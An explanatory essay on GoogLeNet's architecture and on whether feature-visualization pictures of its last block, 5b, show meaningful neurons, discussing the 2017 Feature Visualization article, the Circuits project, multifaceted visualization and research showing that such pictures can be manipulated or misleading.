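# Do single neurons carry meaning in the deepest layers of GoogLeNet?

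## How does GoogLeNet work, and how is a picture of one of its neurons made?

GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, is a neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, designed it for that year's ImageNet challenge, a public image recognition contest, where it took first place in classification. More accurate classifiers overtook it long ago, but researchers still use it to study the inner workings of neural networks. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) describes it as a standard choice for this research, and as apparently still the best option for making easily interpreted pictures of a network's parts. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) is a recent example.

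Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, made a picture for every neuron in the network's nine main blocks. In the first eight blocks, most of the pictures suggest something recognisable, such as a dog's snout or a palm tree. Olah and his colleagues described most of the pictures from the last block, 5b, as "nonsensical collages" and wrote that its neurons no longer seemed to match meaningful ideas.

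The first of those two claims can be true without the second. The procedure that makes a picture has many settings, and it may fail on a neuron that responds quite reliably to one kind of thing. Judging the verdict on 5b therefore requires knowing something about what a neuron computes and how its picture is made.

### From photograph to class probabilities

GoogLeNet takes in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its basic operation is the convolution, in which a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies the values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. A filter with positive weights on the left and negative weights on the right gives a large number wherever a bright area borders a darker one to its right, so it works as a simple edge detector.

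The first layer moves 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the image two pixels at a time, producing 64 maps of 112 by 112 numbers. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, then halves each map's width and height. Two more convolutions increase the number of maps to 192, and another pooling step shrinks each map to 28 by 28.

Nine Inception blocks follow: 3a and 3b, then 4a to 4e, then 5a and 5b. In code they usually carry names like "mixed5b", and *Summit* (2019) follows earlier interpretability research in treating these nine as the network's primary layers. Each block passes the same input through four branches side by side:

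- a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the maps at each position and ignores the neighbouring positions;
- a 3×3 convolution, after a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of maps;
- a 5×5 convolution, after a similar reduction;
- a 3×3 max pooling, followed by a 1×1 convolution.

The block then stacks the outputs of all four branches. Szegedy and colleagues wanted the network to process visual information at several scales at once and to let the next block draw on all of them. The reductions limit the number of weights this requires. In 5b, for instance, the 5×5 branch turns 832 input maps into 128 output maps. A direct 5×5 convolution would need about 2.66 million weights, but reducing the input to 48 maps first cuts this to about 194,000.

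The output of 5b is a 7×7 grid with 1,024 maps: 384 from the 1×1 branch, 384 from the 3×3 branch, 128 from the 5×5 branch and 128 from the pooling branch. What remains of the network after that is short. Average pooling replaces each map by the mean of its 49 values, so the network keeps how strongly a map responded overall and drops where it responded. During training, dropout sets a random 40% of the 1,024 means to zero at each step, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them too heavily. A single linear layer then computes a score, the logit, for each class *k*:

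logit(k) = b(k) + Σ w(k, c) · m(c)

Here m(c) is the mean of map *c*, w(k, c) is a learned weight, b(k) is a learned constant, and the sum runs over all 1,024 maps. Suppose a map has the value 10 at five of its 49 positions and zero elsewhere. Its mean is about 1.02, so if its weight for class k is 0.5, it adds about 0.51 to that class's logit. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

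GoogLeNet has 22 layers with weights, which was deep for 2014, and its designers worried that the training signal would fade on its way back to the early layers. They attached two auxiliary classifiers, small side networks that predict the same 1,000 classes, to the outputs of 4a and 4d. Each has an average pooling layer, a 1×1 convolution with 128 filters, a fully connected layer of 1,024 units, 70% dropout and a linear layer with softmax. Their losses were added to the main loss with a weight of 0.3, and the designers removed both networks after training. Blocks 4e, 5a and 5b come after both attachment points, so only the final classifier's error trained their weights.

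In the contest, the team averaged the predictions of seven such networks over 144 crops of each image. The correct class was missing from the top five guesses for 6.67% of images. With one network and one crop, this error rate was 10.07%, which is the fairer figure for the visualization work because it examines a single network.

Two training runs of the same design do not give the same filters in the same order, so it matters which trained copy of GoogLeNet was used. *Feature Visualization* mentions only that its GoogLeNet had trained on ImageNet. The article's code was released as a library, Lucid, and the notebook for reproducing the article's results loads the trained InceptionV1 that comes with the library. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), which used the same weights, reports one difference from the 2014 design: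 the 3×3 branch of 4a has 204 filters instead of 208.

The version in PyTorch, a common programming framework for neural networks, differs more from the paper. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* adds batch normalization, a rescaling of each map, after every convolution. It also sets the final dropout to 20% and uses 3×3 filters where the paper has 5×5, which a code comment describes as a known bug. A finding about neuron 100 of 5b in Lucid's copy does not apply to neuron 100 of 5b in PyTorch's.

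### Neurons, directions and polysemantic neurons

From here on, a neuron means one map of a layer, or one learned filter that the network applies at every position. Block 5b has 1,024 neurons. A neuron's activation is its value at one position, so each neuron in 5b has 49 activations for a full-size image. *Feature Visualization* instead calls the whole map a "channel" and uses "neuron" for the map at a single position.

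Each activation starts as a weighted sum of activations in the layer below. The network then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so 3.2 stays 3.2 and −1.5 becomes 0. The weights are sometimes fairly easy to interpret. For example, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a car detector in 4c that uses wheel features in the lower part of its window and car-window features in the upper part.

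The receptive field of an activation is the part of the input image that can influence it. It grows with depth because each 3×3 or 5×5 filter combines the receptive fields of neighbouring positions, and each halving of the grid doubles the distance in the image between neighbours. The table gives the grid size and number of neurons for each block in the 2014 design. The last column gives the receptive field size, calculated from the filter sizes and strides along the 5×5 branches, where the field is widest.

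| Block | Grid | Neurons | Widest receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 28×28 | 256 | 59 |
| 3b | 28×28 | 480 | 91 |
| 4a | 14×14 | 512 | 171 |
| 4b | 14×14 | 512 | 235 |
| 4c | 14×14 | 512 | 299 |
| 4d | 14×14 | 528 | 363 |
| 4e | 14×14 | 832 | 427 |
| 5a | 7×7 | 832 | 587 |
| 5b | 7×7 | 1,024 | 715 |

A neuron in 3a can respond to a patch of fur but has no access to the whole dog. From 4b onwards the widest field is larger than the 224-pixel image, and in 5b every position, even one in a corner, can draw on all of it. (When Szegedy and colleagues give the receptive field of their network as 224×224, they mean the size of the input.)

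Single neurons are one way to divide up what a layer represents. At any position, the activations of all 1,024 neurons in 5b form a list of 1,024 numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with 1,024 axes. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and its activation is the weighted sum

v(1) · A(1) + v(2) · A(2) + … + v(1024) · A(1024)

where A(c) is the activation of neuron *c* and v(c) its weight. If one weight is 1 and all others are 0, the direction is a single neuron. Other choices can make sense too. *Feature Visualization* reports that adding a neuron for "black and white" to a neuron for "mosaic" gives a picture of a black-and-white mosaic. The weights that the last layer assigns to one class, say "Siberian husky", also form a direction in 5b.

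Directions become important when a neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. The standard example is neuron 55 of 4e, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The optimized pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items, so Olah and colleagues reject the idea that the neuron detects a shared property, such as a resemblance between headlights and eyes.

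A neuron can respond to varied images without being polysemantic. Neuron 9 of 5a responds to many kinds of balls that look quite different from one another, but "ball" is still one idea. The different appearances of one idea are called its facets. Whether a neuron has many facets or many meanings depends on what a person counts as one idea, which is not always obvious for deep neurons.

### Growing a picture from noise

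Feature visualization uses optimization to make an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron or direction. Unlike training, which adjusts the network's weights, this process keeps the weights fixed and changes the image.

The procedure starts from an image *I* of random noise. The program runs it through the network up to the chosen layer and reads off a number *F*, the objective, which states how strongly the target responds. It then computes the gradient of *F* with respect to the image, that is, for every pixel, how much *F* would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It moves the image a small step in that direction:

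I ← I + η · ∂F/∂I

where η sets the size of the step. After many repetitions the noise has turned into something to which the neuron responds strongly. The method needs no example photographs, only a network whose output changes smoothly enough with its input for the gradient to be useful.

A good deal depends on the choice of *F*. Write A(x, y, c) for the activation of neuron *c* at position (x, y) on a grid of height *H* and width *W*. The objective for a single position is

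F = A(x₀, y₀, c)

with (x₀, y₀) usually at the centre of the grid. The objective for the whole channel is the mean over all positions:

F = (1 / HW) · Σ A(x, y, c)

*Native Objectives*, a page in the manual for Lucent, the PyTorch counterpart to Lucid, explains how images made with the channel and single-position objectives differ. A convolution applies the same filter everywhere, so a pattern that excites the neuron at one position also excites it at others. The channel objective therefore rewards an image that repeats the pattern across the whole frame, while the single-position objective should produce one instance of it.

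Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* come from the channel objective. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* tried both the channel and single-position objectives and kept the channel mean, which gave better results on its tasks. This preference may not hold at every depth, because the appendix to *Feature Visualization* says the single-position objective can often help from layer 4c onward, where the patterns become complex.

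The same method works for targets other than single neurons. Lucent can take a list of weights instead of a neuron and make a picture of a direction. The target can also be the logit or the probability of a class. *Feature Visualization* recommends the logit, because the easiest way to raise a probability is often to make the other classes unlikely, which leaves little of the wanted class in the image. It adds that the probability may also be harder to optimize.

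The objectives in Lucid's tutorial use the neurons' weighted sums before the ReLU. The ReLU outputs zero for any negative sum, and the gradient there is also zero, so an optimizer that starts from noise may be unable to improve the image.

### Why the plain method gives noise, and what the 2017 recipe changes

This procedure, run exactly as described, produces a picture full of fine-grained patterns that look like static but strongly excite the neuron. Carefully tuning the step size does not help. After long optimization, some of what the neuron detects in real photographs appears, but the fine patterns dominate. *Feature Visualization* links these patterns to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes computed to make a classifier mislabel them.

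The authors do not claim to fully understand why these patterns form, but they attribute them partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions. When the gradient passes back through such a step, it reaches some pixels more strongly than their neighbours, in a checkerboard pattern. GoogLeNet halves its grid five times between the input and 5b, so the gradient for a neuron in 5b passes back through five such steps.

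The image needs some constraint to make it look more like a photograph, and researchers had tried several before 2017. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels, or blurring the image at each step, removes the static but also weakens real edges. Another approach searches only among images that a separately trained generator can produce. Those results look the most like photographs, which makes it hard to tell which parts come from the neuron and which from the generator. The 2017 method uses no generator and combines two milder constraints.

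One of them changes how the program describes the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the frame to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. The optimizer adjusts the strengths of these waves (the Fourier coefficients) instead of the pixels, after they are rescaled so that all frequencies have equal energy. Photographs have most of their energy in the broad waves, so after the rescaling a step of a given size changes broad shapes a lot and fine grain only a little. The program also transforms the colours, because a pixel's red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together. The transformation removes this correlation, which was measured in the training set.

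This change of description leaves the set of possible images and the best images in it unchanged, but it changes which direction counts as steepest, and so the route the optimizer takes. "Feature Visualization" does not settle whether the new route leads to the same place faster or to a different place. The old method kept improving the longer it ran, which suggests that the new one is only faster. But with every other constraint switched off, the new description still seemed to reduce the fine patterns, which suggests that it leads to a different place.

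The other measure is to disturb the image before each step. Shifting the image by a pixel or two removes the effect of a pattern that must line up exactly with the network's grid, but not the effect of a dog's snout. The program pads the image by 16 pixels on each side, shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels, scales it by a random factor between 0.95 and 1.05, rotates it by up to 5 degrees in either direction, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding. It then computes the gradient. The full recipe repeats this for 2,560 steps with a learning rate of 0.05, using Adam, a gradient optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate.

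Lucid's tutorial prints the objective after 512 steps, which gives an idea of how the two measures affect it. For neuron 2 of 4a, the objective reaches about 809 when the optimizer works on plain pixels and about 1,191 when it works in the decorrelated Fourier description, so the new description speeds up the optimization. The disturbances lower the objective. For neuron 476 of the same block, it reaches about 2,420 with no disturbance, about 1,853 with shifts of up to 2 pixels, and about 1,196 with a strong mixture of shifts, scalings and rotations.

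The readable picture therefore excites the neuron much less than the one the optimizer finds without constraints. It shows what still excites the neuron after small disturbances to the image, a condition the experimenters chose. They used the same constraints for all nine blocks, which may not suit the deep blocks as well as the middle ones.

### Several pictures at once, and real photographs

The optimizer searches for only one good image, so if a neuron has several facets, the image may show just one of them or blend several together. *Feature Visualization* addresses this by optimizing a batch of images at once and rewarding differences between them. It measures those differences with a method borrowed from artistic style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of a given painting.

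For each image the program computes a Gram matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of neurons *i* and *j* in a layer:

G(i, j) = Σ A(x, y, i) · A(x, y, j)

The sum runs over all positions. An entry is large if the two neurons are active at the same places, wherever in the image those places are. The matrix therefore records which textures and parts occur together and ignores the layout, and two images of the same fur in different arrangements count as nearly alike. Let g(a) be the matrix of image *a* written out as one long list of numbers. The diversity term is

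D = − Σ g(a) · g(b) / (‖g(a)‖ ‖g(b)‖)

summed over all pairs of different images *a* and *b* in the batch. Each fraction is the cosine of the angle between two lists, which equals 1 if the images have the same mixture of features and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. Because of the minus sign, *D* rises as the images grow apart, and the program maximizes it together with the ordinary objective. Lucid's notebook does this for the ball neuron, 9 of 5a, with four images and a weight of 100 on the diversity term. The article's own version of the experiment brought out several types of balls.

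The diversity term can also correct a mistaken reading. A single optimized picture of neuron 143 in 4a shows eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggests that the neuron detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, so fur texture becomes the better guess. The authors acknowledge that the term can also add features unrelated to the neuron, such as stray eyes, and can separate the images in unnatural ways, for example by mixing features of soccer balls and golf balls instead of showing each type separately.

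Dataset examples provide a check that doesn't depend on the procedure. They are real images, usually those from ImageNet that activate the neuron most. For neuron 143, they broadly confirmed the fur hypothesis and included a spoon whose colour and texture were similar enough to dog fur to activate the neuron. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* collects images over a range of activation levels, which shows whether a neuron that responds strongly to one thing also responds weakly to something else.

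Dataset photographs and optimized pictures have opposite weaknesses. If a neuron's top photographs all showed dogs on grass, they wouldn't show whether it responds to the dog or the grass. An optimized picture can settle that, since, as Olah and colleagues point out, everything in it is there because it made the neuron fire more. But an optimized picture may show something that no photograph contains, and it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on ordinary images or whether a second kind of input would also activate it. Neurons that react to several unrelated things start to appear in layer 4d. From that layer upwards, the appendix to *Feature Visualization* advises readers to check what a neuron reacts to against both the diverse optimized pictures and the dataset examples.

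## What did the 2017 article show from layer to layer, and what did it claim about 5b?

*Feature Visualization* opens with a row of pictures from successive layers of GoogLeNet. The captions, which Koop reproduces in a set of slides, are "edges" for the first convolution, "textures" for 3a, "patterns" for 4a, "parts" for 4b and 4c, and "objects" for 4d and 4e. The row ends two blocks before the end of the network. In Google's announcement of the article, the authors wrote that they could visualize what every neuron in GoogLeNet detects, and they described a similar progression. Anyone who saw only the announcement and the opening figure would probably expect the last two blocks to show objects even more clearly. In the appendix, the authors commented briefly on each of the nine blocks, with links to pictures of all their neurons, and gave a less flattering description of the last two.

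### From textures to collages

In 3a the pictures show small textures that repeat across the frame like tiles. The textures in 3b are more complex but still very local. A pooling step follows, and in 4a the authors saw a significant increase in complexity, including the first parts of objects. From 4a to 5a they labelled four sample pictures per block:

| Block | Labels on the sample pictures |
|---|---|
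| 4a | bookshelves; dog eyes; text and rivets; birds |
| 4b | architecture; fluffy rope; trees; billiard balls |
| 4c | palm trees; wheels; dogs on a leash; houses |
| 4d | dog snouts; primates; snake heads; restaurant dishes |
| 4e | turtle shells; ice cream and bread; cat fur; sombreros |
| 5a | candles; balls; brass instruments; traffic lights |

The pictures in 4b start to include surroundings. The tree neuron, for example, responds to trees in front of sky and ground. The article recommends 4c as probably the most rewarding place to start exploring. That layer has many wheel detectors, as well as neurons that respond only to dogs on leashes. However, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* describes the pictures from blocks 4a to 4e as "very abstract" and relies on dataset examples to interpret them, although the two agreed more often than not.

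In 4d, some neurons become more specific, responding for instance to one kind of animal snout, while others respond to several unrelated things. Both tendencies continue in 4e, where many neurons distinguish between animal species or respond to multiple concepts, though the authors noted that these concepts usually still look alike. One neuron responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros, presumably because both are wide and round. The turtle-shell neuron also responds to fretted instruments, such as guitars. Some neurons still detect textures, such as those of bread and cauliflower, but these are more complex than the textures detected in 3a.

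The neuron that responds to both satellite dishes and sombreros has no single subject, because no ordinary category covers the two. It might still detect wide, round things with a rim. A neuron can therefore respond to a definite visual property without matching a semantic idea, and the authors' judgement of 5b is about semantic ideas.

The authors found the pictures in 5a harder to interpret but the concepts behind them "often still quite specific". The four labels for 5a are as concrete as any in the table. The overview has no labels for 5b, or for 3a and 3b.

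### The wording of the claim about 5b

The comment on 5b is three sentences long, and each sentence makes a separate claim:

- The pictures "become mostly nonsensical collages".
- "You may still identify specific subjects", but this usually takes "a combination of diversity and dataset examples", meaning pictures made with the diversity term together with real photographs.
- "Neurons do not seem to correspond to particularly meaningful semantic ideas anymore."

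The authors wrote that the pictures were already harder to read in 5a, although the concepts stayed specific. Something other than poor pictures therefore probably led them to judge the neurons of 5b differently, but they did not say what. They may have looked through the photographs for many neurons and found no common subject, or the collages alone may have persuaded them.

The sentence about specific subjects makes the verdict harder to interpret because "subject" can be read in two ways. It could mean an item that a viewer picks out of a collage, such as a dog's ear among unrelated fragments, or the thing to which the neuron as a whole responds. If the authors meant the second, then some neurons in 5b do have a recognisable meaning that the ordinary picture does not show, and the claim about the neurons is a generalization with exceptions.

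It also contains many hedges ("mostly", "may", "usually", "seem", "particularly"). The appendix gives no count of how many of the 1,024 pictures the authors considered nonsensical, no criterion for calling a picture that, and no test in which other people tried to name what a neuron responds to. It gives none of these for the other eight blocks either, so the contrast between "quite specific" concepts in 5a and the lack of meaningful ones in 5b is based on impressions of both blocks.

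These impressions still deserve some weight. The authors had made pictures of every neuron in all nine blocks with much the same procedure, and they knew what a good picture from 4c or 4d looked like. If the pictures from 5b looked much worse to them, they probably are much worse. That is weaker evidence about the neurons, because a neuron might carry meaning even if its picture is poor.

Other people can at least look at the same neurons in OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website with pictures of every neuron in the main layers of several vision models, including GoogLeNet. OpenAI wanted researchers to be able to check one another's claims about particular neurons, and gives the car detector in 4c (neuron 447) as an example. Anyone can look up that neuron, together with the wheel and window detectors that supposedly feed it (neurons 373 and 237 of 4b), and disagree with the claim. The comment on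 5b names no neuron, so a sceptic would have to look through the whole block or a sample of it.

### A ball neuron and a cat-and-car neuron

*Feature Visualization* treats the ball neuron (neuron 9 of 5a, the block just before 5b) as an example of a "mostly coherent idea" despite its many facets.

Neuron 55 of 4e is the article's example of a neuron that represents a strange mixture of ideas. The article identified cats, foxes and cars in the diverse pictures and summarized them as two types of animal faces plus car bodies. In 2020, *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, described the same neuron as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. It left out the foxes and added the legs. Both descriptions support the main point, that the neuron responds to animals and to cars without any idea that connects them. But the description of this closely studied neuron changed enough that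 a general remark about 1,024 less studied ones needs some caution.

*Zoom In* defines a meaningful feature in its glossary as one that "genuinely responds to an articulable property of the input", even if noisily. The ball neuron easily meets this definition. The cat-and-car neuron is a harder case, because we can only describe what it detects by giving a list.

*Zoom In* also describes how GoogLeNet can build a neuron with several facets. Over three layers, the network keeps one set of neurons for dog heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two sets inhibit each other. Later neurons take input from both sets and respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces, so they have a single meaning, "dog's head", despite having two different sources of input.

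The ball neuron lies one block deeper than the cat-and-car neuron, so depth alone does not decide whether a neuron is coherent. The 2017 article concluded from neurons like 55 of 4e, two blocks before the end, that neurons "are not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network. For 5b, it added the impression that most neurons had no clear meaning.

### The Circuits project

*Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as the opening essay of the Circuits thread, a series of articles by Olah, by then at OpenAI, and collaborators. They studied GoogLeNet's individual neurons and the weights connecting them. They wrote that after "thousands of hours" of this work, they had come to believe that neurons, or in some cases other directions, are typically understandable. They presented this as one of several deliberately speculative claims and acknowledged that other researchers were deeply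 sceptical.

This sounds more optimistic than the 2017 comment on 5b, but the two are compatible, because a claim about the typical neuron of a network can be true even if most neurons in one block are obscure. The phrase "other directions" also allows for a block whose meaning lies in combinations of neurons. And the group counted neurons as "understandable" even if their meaning wasn't obvious at first sight. Their example is a family of early neurons that puzzled them until they noticed that each one responds to fine patterns on one side of its field and coarse patterns on the other, which helps to detect the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Without that explanation, it would be easy to dismiss the pictures of these neurons as meaningless.

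The group also set a much higher standard of evidence than the appendix had. For the curve detectors of 3b, which respond to curved lines in a particular orientation, they offered seven arguments:

1. Optimized pictures for these neurons reliably show curves.
2. The photographs that activate them most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. Artificial drawings of curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
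4. When the researchers rotate a photograph, one neuron gradually falls silent and the neuron for the next orientation takes over.
5. The weights from earlier layers form a recognisable procedure for finding curves.
6. Later neurons that detect circles and spirals use the curve detectors as one would expect.
7. Weights that the researchers set by hand, following their own explanation, largely reproduce the neurons' behaviour.

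For 5b, the appendix uses at most the first two kinds of evidence. *Zoom In* doesn't discuss any 5b neurons. The group considered optimized pictures and photographs together quite a strong argument, even for a feature as complex as a dog's head. They warned that testing such features with artificial images takes a lot of effort, whereas arguments from weights remain easy to apply.

The main difficulty the group admitted was polysemantic neurons, which they called "a major challenge" that significantly limited their ability to reason about networks. If a neuron with five meanings connects to a neuron with five meanings in the next layer, the weight at any one position is a single number, but it links each of the first neuron's meanings to each of the second's, which makes 5 × 5 = 25 connections. A positive weight might exist because cat faces in one layer are good evidence for cats in the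 next, but it will also make car fronts count as evidence for cats, and it will link every other pair of meanings in the same way. A researcher who looks at the weight can't separate the useful link from its side effects. Three of the seven arguments for the curve detectors depend on reading weights, so a block full of polysemantic neurons would weaken the method that the group considered easiest to apply to complex features.

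They suspected that such neurons result from superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over several neurons to save space. They hoped to "unfold" the network into neurons with one meaning each. Gorton (2024) has since split some polysemantic neurons in GoogLeNet's early layers with sparse autoencoders, small networks that express a layer's activity as a sum of learned directions.

In a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that the group understood about 3,000 of roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in early vision. The project uses "early vision" to mean the layers up to and including 3b, which have 1,056 neurons. Eighty per cent of these is about 845, so most of the understood neurons, some 2,150, must be in later layers. Coverage was still much lower after 3b, at roughly a quarter of the remaining 9,000 neurons.

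The figure of 10,000 evidently includes more than the outputs of the nine blocks, which total 5,488. Even if every understood neuron after 3b was one of the 4,752 outputs of blocks 4a to 5b, coverage of those blocks would be only about 45%. By either calculation, the claim that neurons are typically understandable went beyond what the group had established for the deeper layers. The low coverage does not show that the other neurons lack meaning, because it may only reflect that nobody had studied them closely.

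Olah gave no separate figure for 5b. He listed two open questions: how widespread polysemanticity is, and whether anyone could detect it without inspecting neurons by hand. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) has since scored neurons for polysemanticity in two layers of another image network. The median score in the deeper layer was higher than the scores of three quarters of the neurons in the shallower one. The Circuits thread returned to 5b in *Weight Banding*, where Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) described horizontal stripes in the block's weights. Their article is about how the block handles vertical position and does not establish what the block's individual neurons respond to.

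## Can the picture be a collage although the neuron has a meaning?

The 2017 procedure could produce a collage even for a neuron with a clear meaning. The optimizer might merge several views of the same thing, fill the frame with pieces of it, or find a pattern that excites the neuron in a way no photograph does. Some evidence supports each possibility, but most of it comes from class logits or other networks, so it applies to 5b only indirectly.

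### Several facets in one image

A neuron that detects grocery stores must respond to a shopfront seen from the car park as well as to rows of fruit on a shelf. An optimizer that starts from noise is not steered towards either of these facets. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suspected that different areas of the image then develop towards different facets, which would produce a jumble even though the neuron has a single meaning. They worked with a variant of AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier from 2012 that is simpler than GoogLeNet but was also trained on ImageNet.

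Their method leaves the objective alone and changes the starting image. For a class logit such as "bell pepper", it has four steps:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers through the network and record the 4,096 activations that each one produces in the last hidden layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, then place the photographs on a flat map so that those with similar lists lie close together.
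3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest to its centre, pixel by pixel, and start the optimization from this blurred image.

The pictures for "bell pepper" then include a single red pepper on a white background, a group of red peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", some show rows of seats and others show the façade by day or night. Nguyen and colleagues also found that these images had more natural colours and were more coherent than those from earlier methods, though they judged this by eye and acknowledged that it was subjective.

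They don't know exactly why a better start helps. In one experiment, they blended two photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started the optimizer from each blend. It often drew one facet or the other rather than a hybrid, so a neuron with several facets doesn't always produce a merged image. Merging may be more likely when the starting image has no layout, as with the random noise in the 2017 recipe.

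Some facets never appeared in the pictures. A search that started from stuffed peppers ended in a whole pepper, perhaps because the network had never learned to associate the stuffing with bell peppers, or because whole peppers are so common in the training set that the search drifts towards them. A facet missing from the pictures may still activate the neuron.

The problem seems to grow with depth. AlexNet's first two layers showed no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the type of object. If GoogLeNet is similar, its last block should have more facets to merge than any earlier one. This is consistent with 5b, where the diversity term and dataset examples can still bring out specific subjects. But a neuron with many facets can still be readable, as the ball neuron in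 5a shows.

### Fragments repeated across the frame

In 5b, the channel objective may favour fragments over whole objects. Suppose one complete dog produces an activation of 10 at five of the 49 positions and nothing elsewhere, which gives a mean of about 1.02. Eight separate dog ears that each produce an activation of 6 at five positions give a mean of about 4.90, so the optimizer will draw ears.

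Repetition does little harm in an early block, because a repeated texture is still recognisable. In 5b, the activation at each position can depend on the whole image, so the optimizer can adjust one fragment to raise the activation at many positions at once, and the objective does not require a plausible layout. This is an argument from the architecture and the objective, not an experimental result. The natural test would be to also make pictures of the same 5b neurons with the single-position objective, as the 2017 appendix advises for deep layers.

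This change might not be enough. Nguyen and colleagues saw repeated fragments, such as several ostrich heads without bodies, in pictures of AlexNet's class logits. A logit has one value per image, so they were not maximizing a mean over positions. They attributed the repetition to the gradient. Intensifying an ostrich already in the image raises the logit, and so does adding another head, and each optimization step does some of both.

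Their remedy begins with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce one blurred object near the centre. The program then enlarges the canvas and reduces the smoothing while it works mainly on the central area, and a few dozen final steps sharpen the result. For "milk can" this gave a single can. The method makes repetition less likely but does not rule it out. Starting from a mean image also tended to give a centred object, and adding the centre bias did not improve the result substantially further. The 2017 recipe uses neither the centre bias nor a mean image.

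### Images that take another route through the network

A picture can also mislead if the network processes it differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that this is possible by building networks in which it happens. In one of them, they added a small circuit to the last layer of GoogLeNet. Let F be the logit for "feather" and D an output that responds to doughnuts. A separate small classifier, E, looks at the input image and gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an optimized image. The circuit computes

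B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F + k·E − k)

A = B + C

where k is a constant larger than any value of D or F. Take k = 100, D = 3 and F = 8. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is 0, C is 8 and A is 8, the feather value. For an optimized image, E is 0, so B is 3, C is 0 and A is 3, the doughnut value. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its picture shows a doughnut. By replacing D with a filter whose weights contain the Mona Lisa, the researchers obtained a picture that resembles the painting.

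The circuit relies on the small classifier to tell photographs from optimized images, and the classifier was correct for 99.49% of images it had not seen in training. When the researchers manipulated every unit of the last layer in this way, GoogLeNet's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

For ResNet-50, a deeper and more recent network, they did this without a classifier, by adding units that stay at zero unless an activation rises well above the levels that photographs produce. All 512 neurons in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy did not change. This works because optimized images usually activate a neuron much more strongly than photographs do. That gap already existed in the original ResNet-50, so even an unmanipulated picture may show how a neuron behaves at levels it does not reach in normal use.

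Nobody manipulated the GoogLeNet behind the 2017 pictures, so a comparison in an unmanipulated copy is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues picked ten classes at random, made ten pictures for each class's logit, and recorded each layer's activations for these pictures and for ordinary photographs. They measured the similarity of two sets of activations by rank correlation, which is high when the same units are relatively active in both. They rescaled the results so that 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the typical similarity between photographs of the same class.

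Through the first two thirds of the network, the pictures scored close to 0 when compared with photographs of their own class. In these layers, a picture for "cat" resembles photographs of cats about as little as a photograph of a pizza does. The similarity rose in the last third. To check whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, the researchers also tested two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no objects from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were more similar to each other than the pictures were to photographs of their class.

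This is good evidence that the pictures activate GoogLeNet in an unusual way, but its implications for 5b are less clear because the test used class logits, not neurons in 5b. An optimizer can raise a logit only by changing the activations of the 5b neurons that feed it, so some of the similarity near the end of the network is inevitable. The low similarity in earlier layers may arise simply because photographs of a class often share a background as well as an object, and a picture full of fragments lacks that background. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them.

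### How much a maximum reveals

The same researchers asked what anyone could infer about a neuron from its picture alone, even if the optimizer worked perfectly. They treat the neuron as a function *f* that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible image. The visualization supplies the images with the highest and lowest values, along with both values. An observer may use any rule to predict the value of *f* for a new image.

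An observer who always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every neural network function *f* and every rule, there is another neural network function with exactly the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

To see why, suppose an "image" is a single number x between 0 and 1, and *f* has its minimum of 0 at x = 0.2 and its maximum of 1 at x = 0.8. One function with these extremes stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1 at x = 0.8. Another climbs from 0 at x = 0.2 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first equals 0 and the second equals 1, so the observer cannot tell whether the value there is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two functions.

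Stronger assumptions about the function help little. The result also holds for functions that only rise or only fall, and for convex functions the unavoidable error is still at least a quarter of the range. Among the types of function that Geirhos and colleagues examined, only constants and straight lines in one variable guarantee exact prediction.

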